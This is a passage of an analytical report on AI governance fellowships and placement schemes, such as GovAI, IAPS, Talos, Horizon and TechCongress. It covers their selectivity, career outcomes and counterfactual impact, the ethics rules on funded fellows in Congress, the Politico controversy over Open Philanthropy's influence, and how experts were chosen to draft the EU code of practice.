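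For autumn 2026, GovAI redesigned the course for staff of the US government and think tanks. Each week, participants read for three hours and meet for two hours in the evening, in Washington or online. To list the course on a CV, they must attend nine of the twelve sessions, write a short policy memo or op-ed, and pass an oral exam. The course is free and includes dinner, which GovAI plans to keep to $20 per person because officials have to check with their ethics offices whether they may accept it. A congressional aide can apply the course at work right away, while a three-month fellow usually still has to find a relevant job.

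### Who gets in

GovAI hosted 81 three-month fellows in 2025, 125% more than the year before, which implies 36 in 2024. Dividing by each year's applications gives the acceptance rates:

2025: 81 ÷ 18,000 = 0.45%

2024: 36 ÷ 9,700 = 0.37%

Garfinkel's note at the front of the same report gives 74 fellows for 2025, with no explanation of the difference. That count makes the rate 0.41%. On either count, applications were slightly more likely to succeed in 2025 than in 2024, because GovAI added a third cohort and places grew faster than applications.

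These rates make the fellowship look more selective than it is. GovAI counts applications, and the same person can apply to several cohorts. If applicants tried twice on average, 9,000 people competed in 2025 and 0.9% of them got in. The count of 81 fellows also leaves out anyone who turned down an offer. The two counts may not cover the same years either. GovAI planned to send out work tests in January for the summer 2025 cohort, so many of those fellows probably applied in 2024. Many applicants may also have had no realistic chance, so for someone with relevant experience, the share of work-test candidates who win a place would be more useful.

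Competition on this scale takes up applicants' time, which no institute includes in its accounts. A reader commenting on *New talent is coming to AI safety* observed that applicants might collectively spend thousands of hours on a single position. If each of GovAI's 18,000 applications took two hours, which is a guess, applicants would have spent 36,000 hours in total. That is nearly as much time as the 81 fellows put in, which was about 39,000 hours at 40 hours a week for twelve weeks.

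Critics worry that such schemes recruit from a narrow circle, and GovAI's advice to applicants partly supports this concern. GovAI says that recommendations from its network have always been one of its best ways to find strong candidates for its one-year posts. Relying on recommendations favours people who already know someone in the field. GovAI also invites recommendations for its three-month fellowship, but that fellowship is open to applicants from anywhere in the world, and the tests give unknown candidates a chance to stand out.

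IAPS's 2026 cohort of 28 fellows includes a Marine Corps pilot, a retired army officer who taught philosophy at West Point, a former senior UNESCO official and several undergraduates. Their beliefs about AI probably vary less than their professional backgrounds, because a scheme that selects for commitment to its mission will attract few people who think that mission is misguided.

Some American think tanks recruit from other political circles. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* took 20 conservative policy professionals in Washington for eight weeks of part-time study in summer 2026. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, promises congressional staff a "market-oriented lens" in its six-week *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*. These courses widen the range of people who learn about AI policy, but each think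 tank still recruits people likely to share its outlook.

### Four other approaches

IAPS runs the scheme most like GovAI's, but it usually assigns fellows to a project their mentor has already started. Only a few fellows with a strong idea of their own get to pursue it. Fellows who join an existing project spend less time looking for a research question, but they get less practice at choosing one than GovAI's fellows do. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, fellows spend two weeks together in Washington and the other ten weeks in Washington, in London or at home, which suits people who cannot move for three months.

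The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which scientists founded after the Second World War, asks applicants for its *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* to bring a policy idea. The fellowship is for specialists with little policy experience, who keep their jobs and work on it for about five hours a week. They write a memo on one problem in AI safety and work out who would have to act on it. FAS staff then train them to approach those officials and build coalitions. The current cohort meets for a retreat in California in November 2026 and presents its memos in Washington the following February. The fellowship began on 30 September, about three weeks after applications closed on 7 September, although 3,700 people had applied, according to FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026).

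In Brussels, the Talos Network combines training with work experience. About 50 people a year join an eight-week online reading group and attend a one-week summit, where they meet officials and think-tank staff. Talos then finds paid placements for the strongest participants, mostly at think tanks. Placements last four to six months, according to *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* by the Centre for Future Generations, which hosts some of the placements. In an appeal to donors, the Talos Network put the cost of a six-month junior placement at €20,000.

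| Scheme | Length | Pay | Main audience | Outcomes it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, London | 12 weeks, full-time | £12,000 | Newcomers to AI governance, at any career stage | About 60% of alumni in a longer-term AI governance role after a year |
| IAPS | 12 weeks, usually full-time | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | Professionals moving into AI policy | Examples of employers |
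| FAS | 5 months, 5 hours a week | $5,000 | Early- and mid-career specialists new to policy | A policy memo from each fellow |
| Talos | 9 weeks, then 4–6 months for those placed | Paid placement | People starting or changing careers in Europe | 58 of 83 alumni in AI policy or safety |

African schemes are smaller and have less money. Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, appointed four researchers for three months in 2026, who all have, or are studying for, a doctorate from a Southern African university. They help develop the institute's framework for studying whether AI is just (*RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows*, 2026). The ILINA Program, which began in Nairobi, starts from long-term risk instead. The first topic in its *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* is how African governments could regulate AI in line with safety objectives.

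Fellowships differ widely in pay. In an appeal for donations, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the ILINA Program said it wanted to pay each junior fellow $12,000, to match other fellowships on AI risk. Code for Africa's *AI Ethics Fellowship* pays $500 a month for three months, an eighth of that sum. ILINA counts it as a success when its alumni join leading fellowships elsewhere, but visa rules limit which ones they can join. GovAI can sponsor a three-month British visa, but its Washington fellowship accepts only people who already have the right to work in the United States. IAPS lets fellows work from many countries, but they must get their own visa for the two weeks in Washington.

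### What alumni do next

GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows hold longer-term jobs in AI governance one year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. Outsiders cannot check the figure without the number of alumni it covers or a list of the jobs that count. The figure also leaves out the class of 2025, which was more than twice as large as the previous class and had finished less than a year before GovAI published its report.

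The Talos Network reports a higher rate than GovAI. Between 2022 and 2025, 58 of 83 Talos alumni (70%) moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. Talos includes safety jobs in this rate, while GovAI counts them among other outcomes, so the higher rate does not show that Talos does better. Talos also says that its alumni network has more than 100 members, so some alumni seem to be missing from the 83.

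Talos also told donors that a 2025 survey had ranked it the second-best source of AI policy talent in the world. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours conducted that survey with 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. *Survey results* (2025) reports which steps they recommended to help job-seekers build their skills. Courses by BlueDot, a training organisation, came first, Talos second and GovAI's fellowships fourth. The ranking is good evidence that employers think well of Talos, but it does not measure how many people they hired from it.

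One career can also count as a success for several schemes. Dave Banerjee studied compute governance as a GovAI summer fellow in 2025, then became an IAPS fellow and is now a researcher there. Conor McGlynn, a doctoral student at Harvard, was in IAPS's 2025 cohort and is later listed as a fellow in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). Adding up the schemes' alumni would count such people twice, and a second fellowship may mean that the first did not lead straight to a job.

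Other fellows already work in AI policy when they start. IAPS's 2026 cohort includes an official from Britain's AI Security Institute, an Australian civil servant who helped set up his country's equivalent, and a researcher on AI policy at a Brussels think tank. If they are still in the field a year later, the fellowship will not be the reason they entered it, though it may have made them better at their work.

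### How many people a fellowship adds

Estimating a fellowship's effect requires knowing what its fellows would have done without it. If a share p of its N fellows work in the field a year later, and a share q of equally able applicants it rejected do too, the fellowship adds N × (p − q) people to the field.

For GovAI in 2025, N is 81 and p is about 60%, so about 49 fellows should stay in the field. The value of q is unknown. If it is 40%, which is purely an assumption, about 32 of the fellows would have entered anyway, and the programme added

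81 × (0.60 − 0.40) ≈ 16 people.

At that rate, GovAI trains five fellows for each person it adds to the field. At current London pay, five fellows cost £60,000, excluding supervisors' time and office space. The number of people added depends heavily on what share of rejected applicants would have entered the field anyway. If the share is 20%, the programme added 32 people. At 50% it added eight, and at 60% it added nobody. The share could well be high, since people who nearly win a place at GovAI are strong candidates for IAPS or Talos.

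GovAI could replace the assumption with data. It already tests and interviews its finalists, so it could identify those who narrowly missed a place and ask where they work one year and three years later. For a fairer comparison, it could draw lots among finalists with almost equal scores, so that only chance decides who gets a place. GovAI says it has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, and adding rejected finalists would be a modest extension.

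One year of records would give only a rough answer. With 81 fellows, 81 near-misses and the shares assumed above, the margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 15 points either way, so the programme could have added between 4 and 28 people. Several years of records would narrow this range.

The formula also assumes that the field has room for everyone. If an institute has one vacancy and a former fellow takes it, the number of researchers stays the same, and the gain is the difference between the fellow's work and the runner-up's. A reader raised this point under Talos's appeal, asking whether its fellows do more to reduce the risk from AI than whoever would otherwise have got the job. On the other hand, the formula leaves out fellows who would have entered the field anyway but start a year earlier or do better work. It also doesn't count the benefit when a fellow discovers in three months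 that the career does not suit them, which saves both the fellow and a future employer a longer mistake.

### Too many researchers for the posts?

GovAI cannot employ most of the people it trains. Its research team gained six people in 2025, while it hosted 81 fellows. It planned to grow the team by 25 to 50% in 2026, which would add four to nine people, and expected to host about 100 fellows that year. IAPS plans to take up to 45 fellows in its spring 2027 cohort alone. Other institutes, governments and companies would have to hire nearly all of these fellows.

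It is hard to say how many suitable vacancies exist. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses three years of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. These average roughly 1,200 a year, but they cover all of AI safety and security and include leadership positions, so only some would suit a new policy researcher. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviewed what had been written about hiring by late April 2026 and found that often the only sources were outdated or unreliable.

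Employers seem to lack people who can lead work independently more than they lack beginners. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers at more than ten organisations struggled to find such people. That sample is small, as is the one from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and held 23 interviews in late 2025. Most of those interviews concerned technical work, and only a few concerned governance. Still, a three-month fellowship gives someone one finished project, which falls short of a record of leading others. More than half of IAPS's last cohort extended their stay by four to twelve weeks, perhaps because they had useful work to finish or because they had no job to go to.

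GovAI has responded by training people for other kinds of work. It tried an Applied Track in summer 2026 and is running it again in winter 2027 at the same pay. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, the field is especially short of operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who can work with policymakers. GovAI is looking for applicants with experience in such jobs, and also takes researchers who want to change direction.

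Applied fellows work on projects that GovAI or a partner organisation proposes. In summer 2026 the partners included the AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Past projects include running a series of events, designing a course for policymakers and automating an organisation's internal work. A fellow who does this kind of work for a possible employer may have a better chance of a job there than one who writes a report alone. IAPS now has an applied track too, and fellows on it have run policy workshops and helped assess grant applications.

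GovAI's other large change was to start running fellowships in Washington, first in October 2025 and again from June to August 2026. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists 16 fellows, and the page for the London winter cohort lists 36. To reach its target of about 100 fellows for the year, GovAI would have needed about 48 more in London that summer, when it introduced the Applied Track. Another Washington cohort starts in January 2027. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers fellows $21,000, up from $18,000 in its *DC Fellowship 2025/26*. The first results on GovAI's one-year measure are due at the end of 2026 for the autumn 2025 cohort and in the second half of 2027 for the first applied fellows.

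## Placing researchers inside government

Placement fellowships are meant to fill a need in government offices that lack people who understand AI. A non-profit selects an expert, usually pays them, and helps them find a year or two of work in one of these offices. By contrast, most people who finish a training fellowship leave with a paper and still need an employer.

Travis Moore worked for a Democratic member of the House of Representatives for six years. In Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*, he recalls being "increasingly underwater" as questions about technology came up, with few experts to ask. Congress had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Pay makes them difficult to replace. When Moore proposed a fellowship in 2013 and 2014, most people he spoke to in the technology industry doubted that anyone would give up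 a high salary to work in a congressional office. He founded TechCongress anyway, modelling it on a scheme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year.

In Politico's critical October 2023 report *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Remco Zwetsloot, co-founder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, said that government offices need their own specialists partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. He said these specialists would ideally be permanent staff, and he hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

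### Assignments to federal agencies

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a US federal agency can borrow an employee from a state government, a university or certain other organisations. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), a non-profit qualifies only if one of its principal functions is to provide research, advice, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The non-profit sends the agency its articles of incorporation, bylaws and proof of tax status, and the agency decides whether to certify it. Federally funded research centres, some of which RAND runs, are eligible if they appear on an official list.

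*Intergovernment Personnel Act*, from the federal government's personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), describes the next steps. The parties sign an agreement that covers the person's duties, supervision and pay. The host agency may bear all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that whichever organisation benefits more should normally pay more, but an agency can still get a researcher for free if the non-profit is willing. An assignment lasts up to two years, with a possible extension of two more, and either organisation can end it at any time.

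A person on detail remains an employee of the non-profit for most purposes and keeps the leave and benefits it provides. The agency can instead give them a temporary appointment, which makes them a federal employee until it ends. In either case they may lead a project but may not appraise or discipline federal staff.

Federal conflict-of-interest law bars both groups from taking part in a matter in which they, their family or the organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. It also bars them from acting as anyone's agent in dealings with the government. These rules would keep an employee of a chip company out of a decision on chip exports. They would probably allow someone from a non-profit to take part even if its main donor believes that chip exports are dangerous, because a belief is not a financial interest. Much of the controversy over placement fellowships concerns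 this kind of donor influence.

The Act suits established researchers on loan better than newcomers. Participants must have worked for the lending organisation in a career position for at least 90 days, and the agreement should guarantee them their old job or a comparable one afterwards. OPM also says that agencies should not offer permanent posts to people on assignment, and that the programme is not a means of changing careers. Horizon, however, aims to start careers in public service. It pays a full-time salary only once a placement begins, so it is unclear how a new fellow would meet the 90-day rule. Some fellows may enter agencies under other legal powers.

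### Fellows in Congress

Politico reported that the same Act allows non-profits to pay fellows on Capitol Hill, and other outlets repeated this, but the claim is doubtful. The Code of Federal Regulations lists the legislative bodies that count as agencies under the Act. The list includes the Library of Congress, the Botanic Garden and the defunct Office of Technology Assessment, but no member's office or committee. OPM can add similar legislative agencies, but the Senate and the House have their own rules on what fellows there may do.

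The U.S. Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021) allows an office to take part in a fellowship only if the supervising senator judges that it is primarily of educational benefit to the fellow. A rule in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires outsiders who work in the Senate to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct as if they were employees.

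The Senate also bars fellows from handling issues related to the interests of the "individual company or industry" that funds them, according to *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Fellows' supervisors must report how much outside pay they receive and who provides it. The House has a similar restriction on fellows' work but does not require offices to disclose who funds their fellows. Its ethics manual, quoted in POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, lets an employer keep paying a fellow in a mid-career education programme.

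Disclosure is compulsory in the Senate, but POGO's *Congress Needs More Transparency to Reduce Industry Influence*, which analysed more than 2,000 Senate forms, found that senators did not consistently follow the rules. It also found that fellows sometimes worked on legislation directly affecting the industries that paid them. The forms covered fellows of every kind, so the findings show a weakness in enforcement but are not specific to AI fellows.

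The educational test also fits poorly with the purpose of these programmes. Moore and Zwetsloot both describe fellows as a remedy for a shortage of expertise, which implies that the office benefits at least as much as the fellow. The test probably excludes very few people, because a senator can truthfully say that a year in Congress teaches an engineer a great deal.

### Horizon and TechCongress

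Horizon places fellows in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Applicants for the cohort that starts work in 2027 answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and do a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon plans to make most offers by the end of November 2026. The programme includes ten weeks of part-time remote training, according to an advertisement on a Rutgers University jobs site.

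Fellows then choose which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews, but the office decides whether to make an offer. Most fellows receive several offers, and nearly all find a placement. Horizon pays their salary and benefits, while the office supervises and directs their work.

TechCongress recruits technologists from the private and public sectors and places them only in Congress, for a year. They may not get the placement they expect. Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection when she applied in 2019, but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. There she worked on a bill to extend broadband to underserved areas and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets.

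| | Horizon | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 2022 | In its 11th year in 2026 |
| Hosts | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | Congress |
| Length | 1–2 years | 1 year |
| Scale | More than 85 current and former fellows by mid-2025 | 140 placed; 16 in the class of 2026 |
| Party balance in Congress | 9 fellows in Republican offices, 6 in Democratic ones | Offices of both parties |
| Careers afterwards | All in policy, public service or graduate study | Two-thirds in public service or non-profits |

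The party figures for Horizon's fellows come from a critical 2025 Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. With only fifteen fellows, a nine-to-six split does not suggest favouritism towards either party. RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation have also taken Horizon fellows. But party balance is a weak test of Horizon's neutrality, because politicians of both parties can share a donor's concern about AI.

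The two programmes' career figures are not directly comparable. Horizon recruits people who already want to work in policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page for potential donors, states that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. A copy of Horizon's advertisement on the job site Rise gives the same rate but also counts graduate programmes. Some fellows spend their placement at a think tank, so they can stay in policy without having worked for the government.

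A third of TechCongress fellows leave public service and non-profits, which is unsurprising because the programme recruits from an industry that pays much better. The two-thirds who stay number about 93 if the 140 placements exclude the class of 2026, or about 83 of the 124 who have finished if they include it. As with training fellowships, there is no comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

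A fellowship may help even someone who already works in policy. Lars Erik Schonander was briefing congressional staff for the Foundation for American Innovation when he began to find it odd to recommend policies without having worked in Congress. As a TechCongress fellow, he spent a year with the Senate Small Business Committee, where he helped draft proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar programme that supports research by small companies. He told Roll Call that he came away with a better sense of the problems members and their staff face.

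These programmes are small compared with the shortage. The 16 TechCongress fellows of 2026 could serve at most 3% of the 535 voting members of Congress, even if none of them worked for a committee. But a few fellows can have a lot of influence if they all work for the legislators who write AI bills.

TechCongress and Horizon both pay their fellows with money from outside government, but critics have focused on Horizon's donors. Its seed funding of $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, whose main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Washington Examiner reported that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave another $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon told the newspaper that its donors now span the ideological spectrum.

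### Secondments and British fellows

In a secondment, an institute lends one of its employees to a government or an international body. GovAI has seconded people to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. A researcher at DSIT can help with one government's policy, while the OECD's staff write standards and comparisons that many governments use.

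A secondment benefits the institute as well as the host, because the researcher normally returns with a better idea of what officials need and how they make decisions. Horizon fellows, by contrast, have no research job at Horizon to return to. A secondment also creates a stronger potential conflict of interest, because the researcher may have to judge proposals that colleagues at the institute wrote. The department can reduce this risk by keeping the researcher out of decisions about the institute's work.

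In January 2026 the British government announced a group of AI fellows funded by the developer Meta. According to DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, Meta provides $1 million and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, runs the programme. The fellows spend a year building open-source tools. One project analyses images and video to help councils decide which transport repairs to do first, and another develops AI that defence and security teams can run offline. The four experts DSIT named were three university researchers and a data scientist from the Turing Institute.

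The Turing Institute had recently changed direction under government pressure. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta* reports that in July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the institute to concentrate on defence, national security and national technological independence. The institute then closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit these priorities.

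Meta's fellows build software, so they have less chance to influence AI law than someone in a senator's office. Meta could still benefit, because it releases some AI models for anyone to download, and a public body that builds its tools on one may keep using it. Meta's role is at least public, since the government named the company and the amount in its announcement. A reader of a Horizon fellow's biography in 2023 would have had to trace the money back through a second organisation.

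### What Politico reported

Politico published its investigation while the Senate was considering how to regulate AI. It reported that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees that handle AI.

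Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. Several critics inferred a conflict of interest from these facts. Tim Stretton of POGO argued that the AI industry was in effect "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write its own rules. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that licensing would protect the few companies able to comply with it. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure and thought Horizon's role suggested an attempt to hide where the money came from.

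Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated its funders or grantees. He said rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic while sparing smaller ones. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy. Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that other organisations, including TechCongress, pay fellows in Congress.

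The Senate's rule on "company or industry" funding can be read to support either side. If Open Philanthropy counts as a charity with opinions about AI, the rule does not cover its fellows. If its founder's investment makes it part of the industry, fellows should not have been working on AI, and Horizon could hardly place anyone in the Senate to do so. The money also passed through Horizon, which makes it harder to tell whether the rule applies. Moskovitz's pledge weakens the financial argument but does not address the concern about his policy views.

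A few days later, Lazzaro (2023) went further in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, telling readers of a Fortune newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" exerting influence. However, Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

### Three separate accusations

The report combined facts about who worked where with several claims about the effects. The evidence for those claims differs, so it helps to consider them separately.

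The first accusation is that the funder chooses the fellows. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. The document also said it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. This language was gone from Horizon's page by the time of Politico's report. Zwetsloot said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, and Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still consulting for it.

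The document is good evidence that the funder's priorities influenced how the programme first described its ideal candidates, but it does not show that Open Philanthropy picked anyone. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic predictions about AI or heavy regulation of it. Such examples show that dissenters can get in, but not how common they are. An anonymous survey of applicants' opinions before selection would show whether Horizon favours those who agree with its main donor.

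The concentration of fellows around Schumer's allies is not conclusive either. Zwetsloot said Horizon does not direct anyone to a particular office. Fellows who want to work on AI will naturally apply to senators who are writing AI bills, and those senators have the greatest need for technical help. Still, a funder can influence the outcome without choosing anyone, by paying for experts in AI and biosecurity rather than, for example, labour law or civil rights.

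The second accusation, that fellows steer bills, could mean only that they help to write policy, which is part of an adviser's job. There is plenty of evidence that they do. Open Philanthropy mentioned "drafting legislation" in its description of the programme. Photographs showed two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI with technology executives. Houed and Schonander did comparable work for TechCongress.

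It is much harder to show that a fellow moved a bill towards a donor's goals and away from what the legislator wanted. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing, but insisted that the senator made his own decisions. Martin Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow. Todd Young's said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law that subsidises chip factories and research. These offices had reason to play down outside influence, but their answers are specific enough that a former colleague could contradict them.

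A later case concerns chip export controls, which many effective altruists support. The Washington Examiner found that one Horizon fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, while another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office while it was drafting letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. Later, in August 2025, he introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

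This shows that a fellow had access to Banks's office before it drafted the bill, but not that the fellow was still there when the drafting began. There is no draft to show which words, if any, came from the fellow. There is also little reason to think Banks needed persuading, since security hawks in Congress supported export controls for their own reasons. The offers of permanent jobs may be the more important finding, because they show how a donor's one- or two-year grant can affect who works in government long after it ends.

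The third accusation is that Horizon and the wider network around Open Philanthropy draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Raji listed bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy as the neglected problems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, argued that Congress tends to make one attempt to address a technology and then lose interest. If so, time spent on speculative dangers leaves less for present ones. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can and should study both.

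Politico relied on expert opinion for this claim and did not measure congressional attention. Some of its reporting points the other way. The House Science Committee said that its fellow worked on innovation and competitiveness as well as on trustworthy and fair AI. In September 2023, Senator Cory Booker attended a Capitol Hill briefing that civil-rights and consumer groups held on existing harms. Raji replied that her side had far less money and organisation. Her concern is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the hearings and bills of offices that hosted fellows with those of similar offices that did not, before and after the fellows arrived. Even then, a difference might appear because offices already turning towards long-term risk were more likely to recruit a Horizon fellow.

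### Jade Leung and Dean Ball

Some researchers take a government job instead of a fellowship. The government pays them, and they can hold authority that a visiting fellow lacks.

Jade Leung helped found GovAI and was its head of research and partnerships. BusinessCloud dates her time there from 2017 to 2020, which includes the Oxford programme that preceded GovAI. She moved to OpenAI, became its governance lead, and was a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper whose appendix suggested a compute threshold. In October 2023 she left for the British government body that became the AI Security Institute, where she was chief technology officer and oversaw tests of dangerous capabilities in advanced models.

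Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made Jade Leung his AI adviser in August 2025. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she reported directly to him and to the technology secretary, and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute. GovAI's page *Jade Leung* listed her as an affiliate while she held both posts.

Jade Leung gave up the two full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She is now vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, set up the taskforce to use AI to improve public services and raise growth. Patrick Vallance chairs it and reports directly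 to Burnham, according to *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

Leung's career resembles the pattern Peter Haas described, in which experts gain lasting influence by taking government posts. She also moved directly from OpenAI to the institute, which tests developers' models. Her knowledge of how OpenAI works was presumably part of her value to the institute, but because she worked there, outsiders have reason to ask how the institute handles conflicts of interest. No public evidence suggests that she favoured her former employer.

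Dean Ball came from a different political circle. He had worked at the Hoover Institution and was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, where he wrote sceptically about state regulation of AI. In April 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser and helped draft the AI Action Plan, which the administration published in July. He left in August and became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation.

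President Trump had ordered the plan in January 2025, three months before Ball arrived, and had made American dominance in AI its aim. Ball could therefore influence its details far more than its direction. He came through free-market think tanks, which shows that researchers also enter government from well outside the circle around Open Philanthropy.

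## Advising governments on rules and standards

Jade Leung and Dean Ball left research to work in government, but most people at AI policy research organisations advise officials from outside. Their influence depends largely on the form of their advice, which ranges from a short statement at a hearing to the text of a rule.

### Five forms of advice

| Form | Who asks | Who decides | What the public usually sees |
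|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | A committee of legislators | The legislators, who need not respond | The written statement and a record of the hearing |
| Consultation response | A department or regulator, often inviting anyone to reply | Officials | A summary, and sometimes the responses |
| Commissioned study | A minister, governor or agency | The authors choose the findings, and the client chooses whether to act | Usually the finished report |
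| Seat on an expert group | The agency that appoints the members | The members agree on an opinion, and officials choose whether to follow it | The members' names and some of their opinions |
| Drafting the text | The body that has to approve the rule | Officials accept, change or reject the draft | The drafts, but seldom who proposed each change |

The forms of advice lower in the table give advisers more power because they are harder for officials to disregard. A senator can ignore a witness's proposal, but an official who dislikes a clause in a finished draft has to write a better one and defend it to everyone who accepted the original.

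In 2023, RAND's Alstott proposed a compute threshold in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. A consultation response usually carries less weight than testimony because it competes with many others. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models in the EU, received almost 430 submissions to its 2024 consultation on these models. GovAI staff have also given expert opinions on which models and companies the EU AI Act covers, through the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. This work is closer to a commissioned study because officials chose the question.

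The EU's Scientific Panel on AI has 60 expert members and first met in 2026. Its members can formally alert the AI Office to a model they consider dangerous, and the Office may then investigate. In its call for candidates, the European Commission (2025) required members to be independent of every AI provider when they applied and throughout their term. It also sought one to three nationals of each member state, if suitable people applied.

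Private advice is hard to classify in the table. RAND's recommendations for President Biden's 2023 executive order may have come close to drafting, but none of what RAND sent is public.

### How the EU chose its drafters

The EU AI Act leaves the details of how providers should assess and reduce systemic risks to a code of practice, which providers may use to show that they comply. The Act does not specify who should write the code. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the AI Office first leaned towards a closed process and appointed independent chairs only after outside pressure.

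The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) opened on 30 July and closed less than four weeks later. Companies had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to, while campaign groups had to be based there and represent a wider group of people. Academics and independent experts took part as individuals and could live anywhere, which made it easy for researchers from London or Stanford to join. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting.

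The AI Office chose chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups from the experts who volunteered. It looked for expertise, experience running such a process, and independence, which it defined as having no financial or other interest that could affect a person's impartiality. Candidates had to declare their interests, but the Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations of those it appointed.

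The drafting posts were unpaid and required weekly work, with more intensive periods, from September 2024 to April 2025. These terms favoured people whose employers could cover their living costs, which is easier for a university or a well-funded institute than for a small charity.

The Commission's announcement, reprinted in IEU Monitoring (2024), lists the thirteen people appointed. Nine worked or studied at universities, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards. Daniel Privitera, one of his vice-chairs, ran the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal risk management, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI became one of its vice-chairs. Anderljung had been a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

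The independence test covered candidates' interests at the time they applied, and the criteria set no conditions on later jobs. According to GovAI's list of speakers for an event, by November 2025, four months after the Code came out, Bengio's other vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was working on international policy at Anthropic, which had signed the Code. No public evidence suggests that he favoured the company while drafting, but a waiting period would have prevented doubts about whether he did.

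### From first draft to final text

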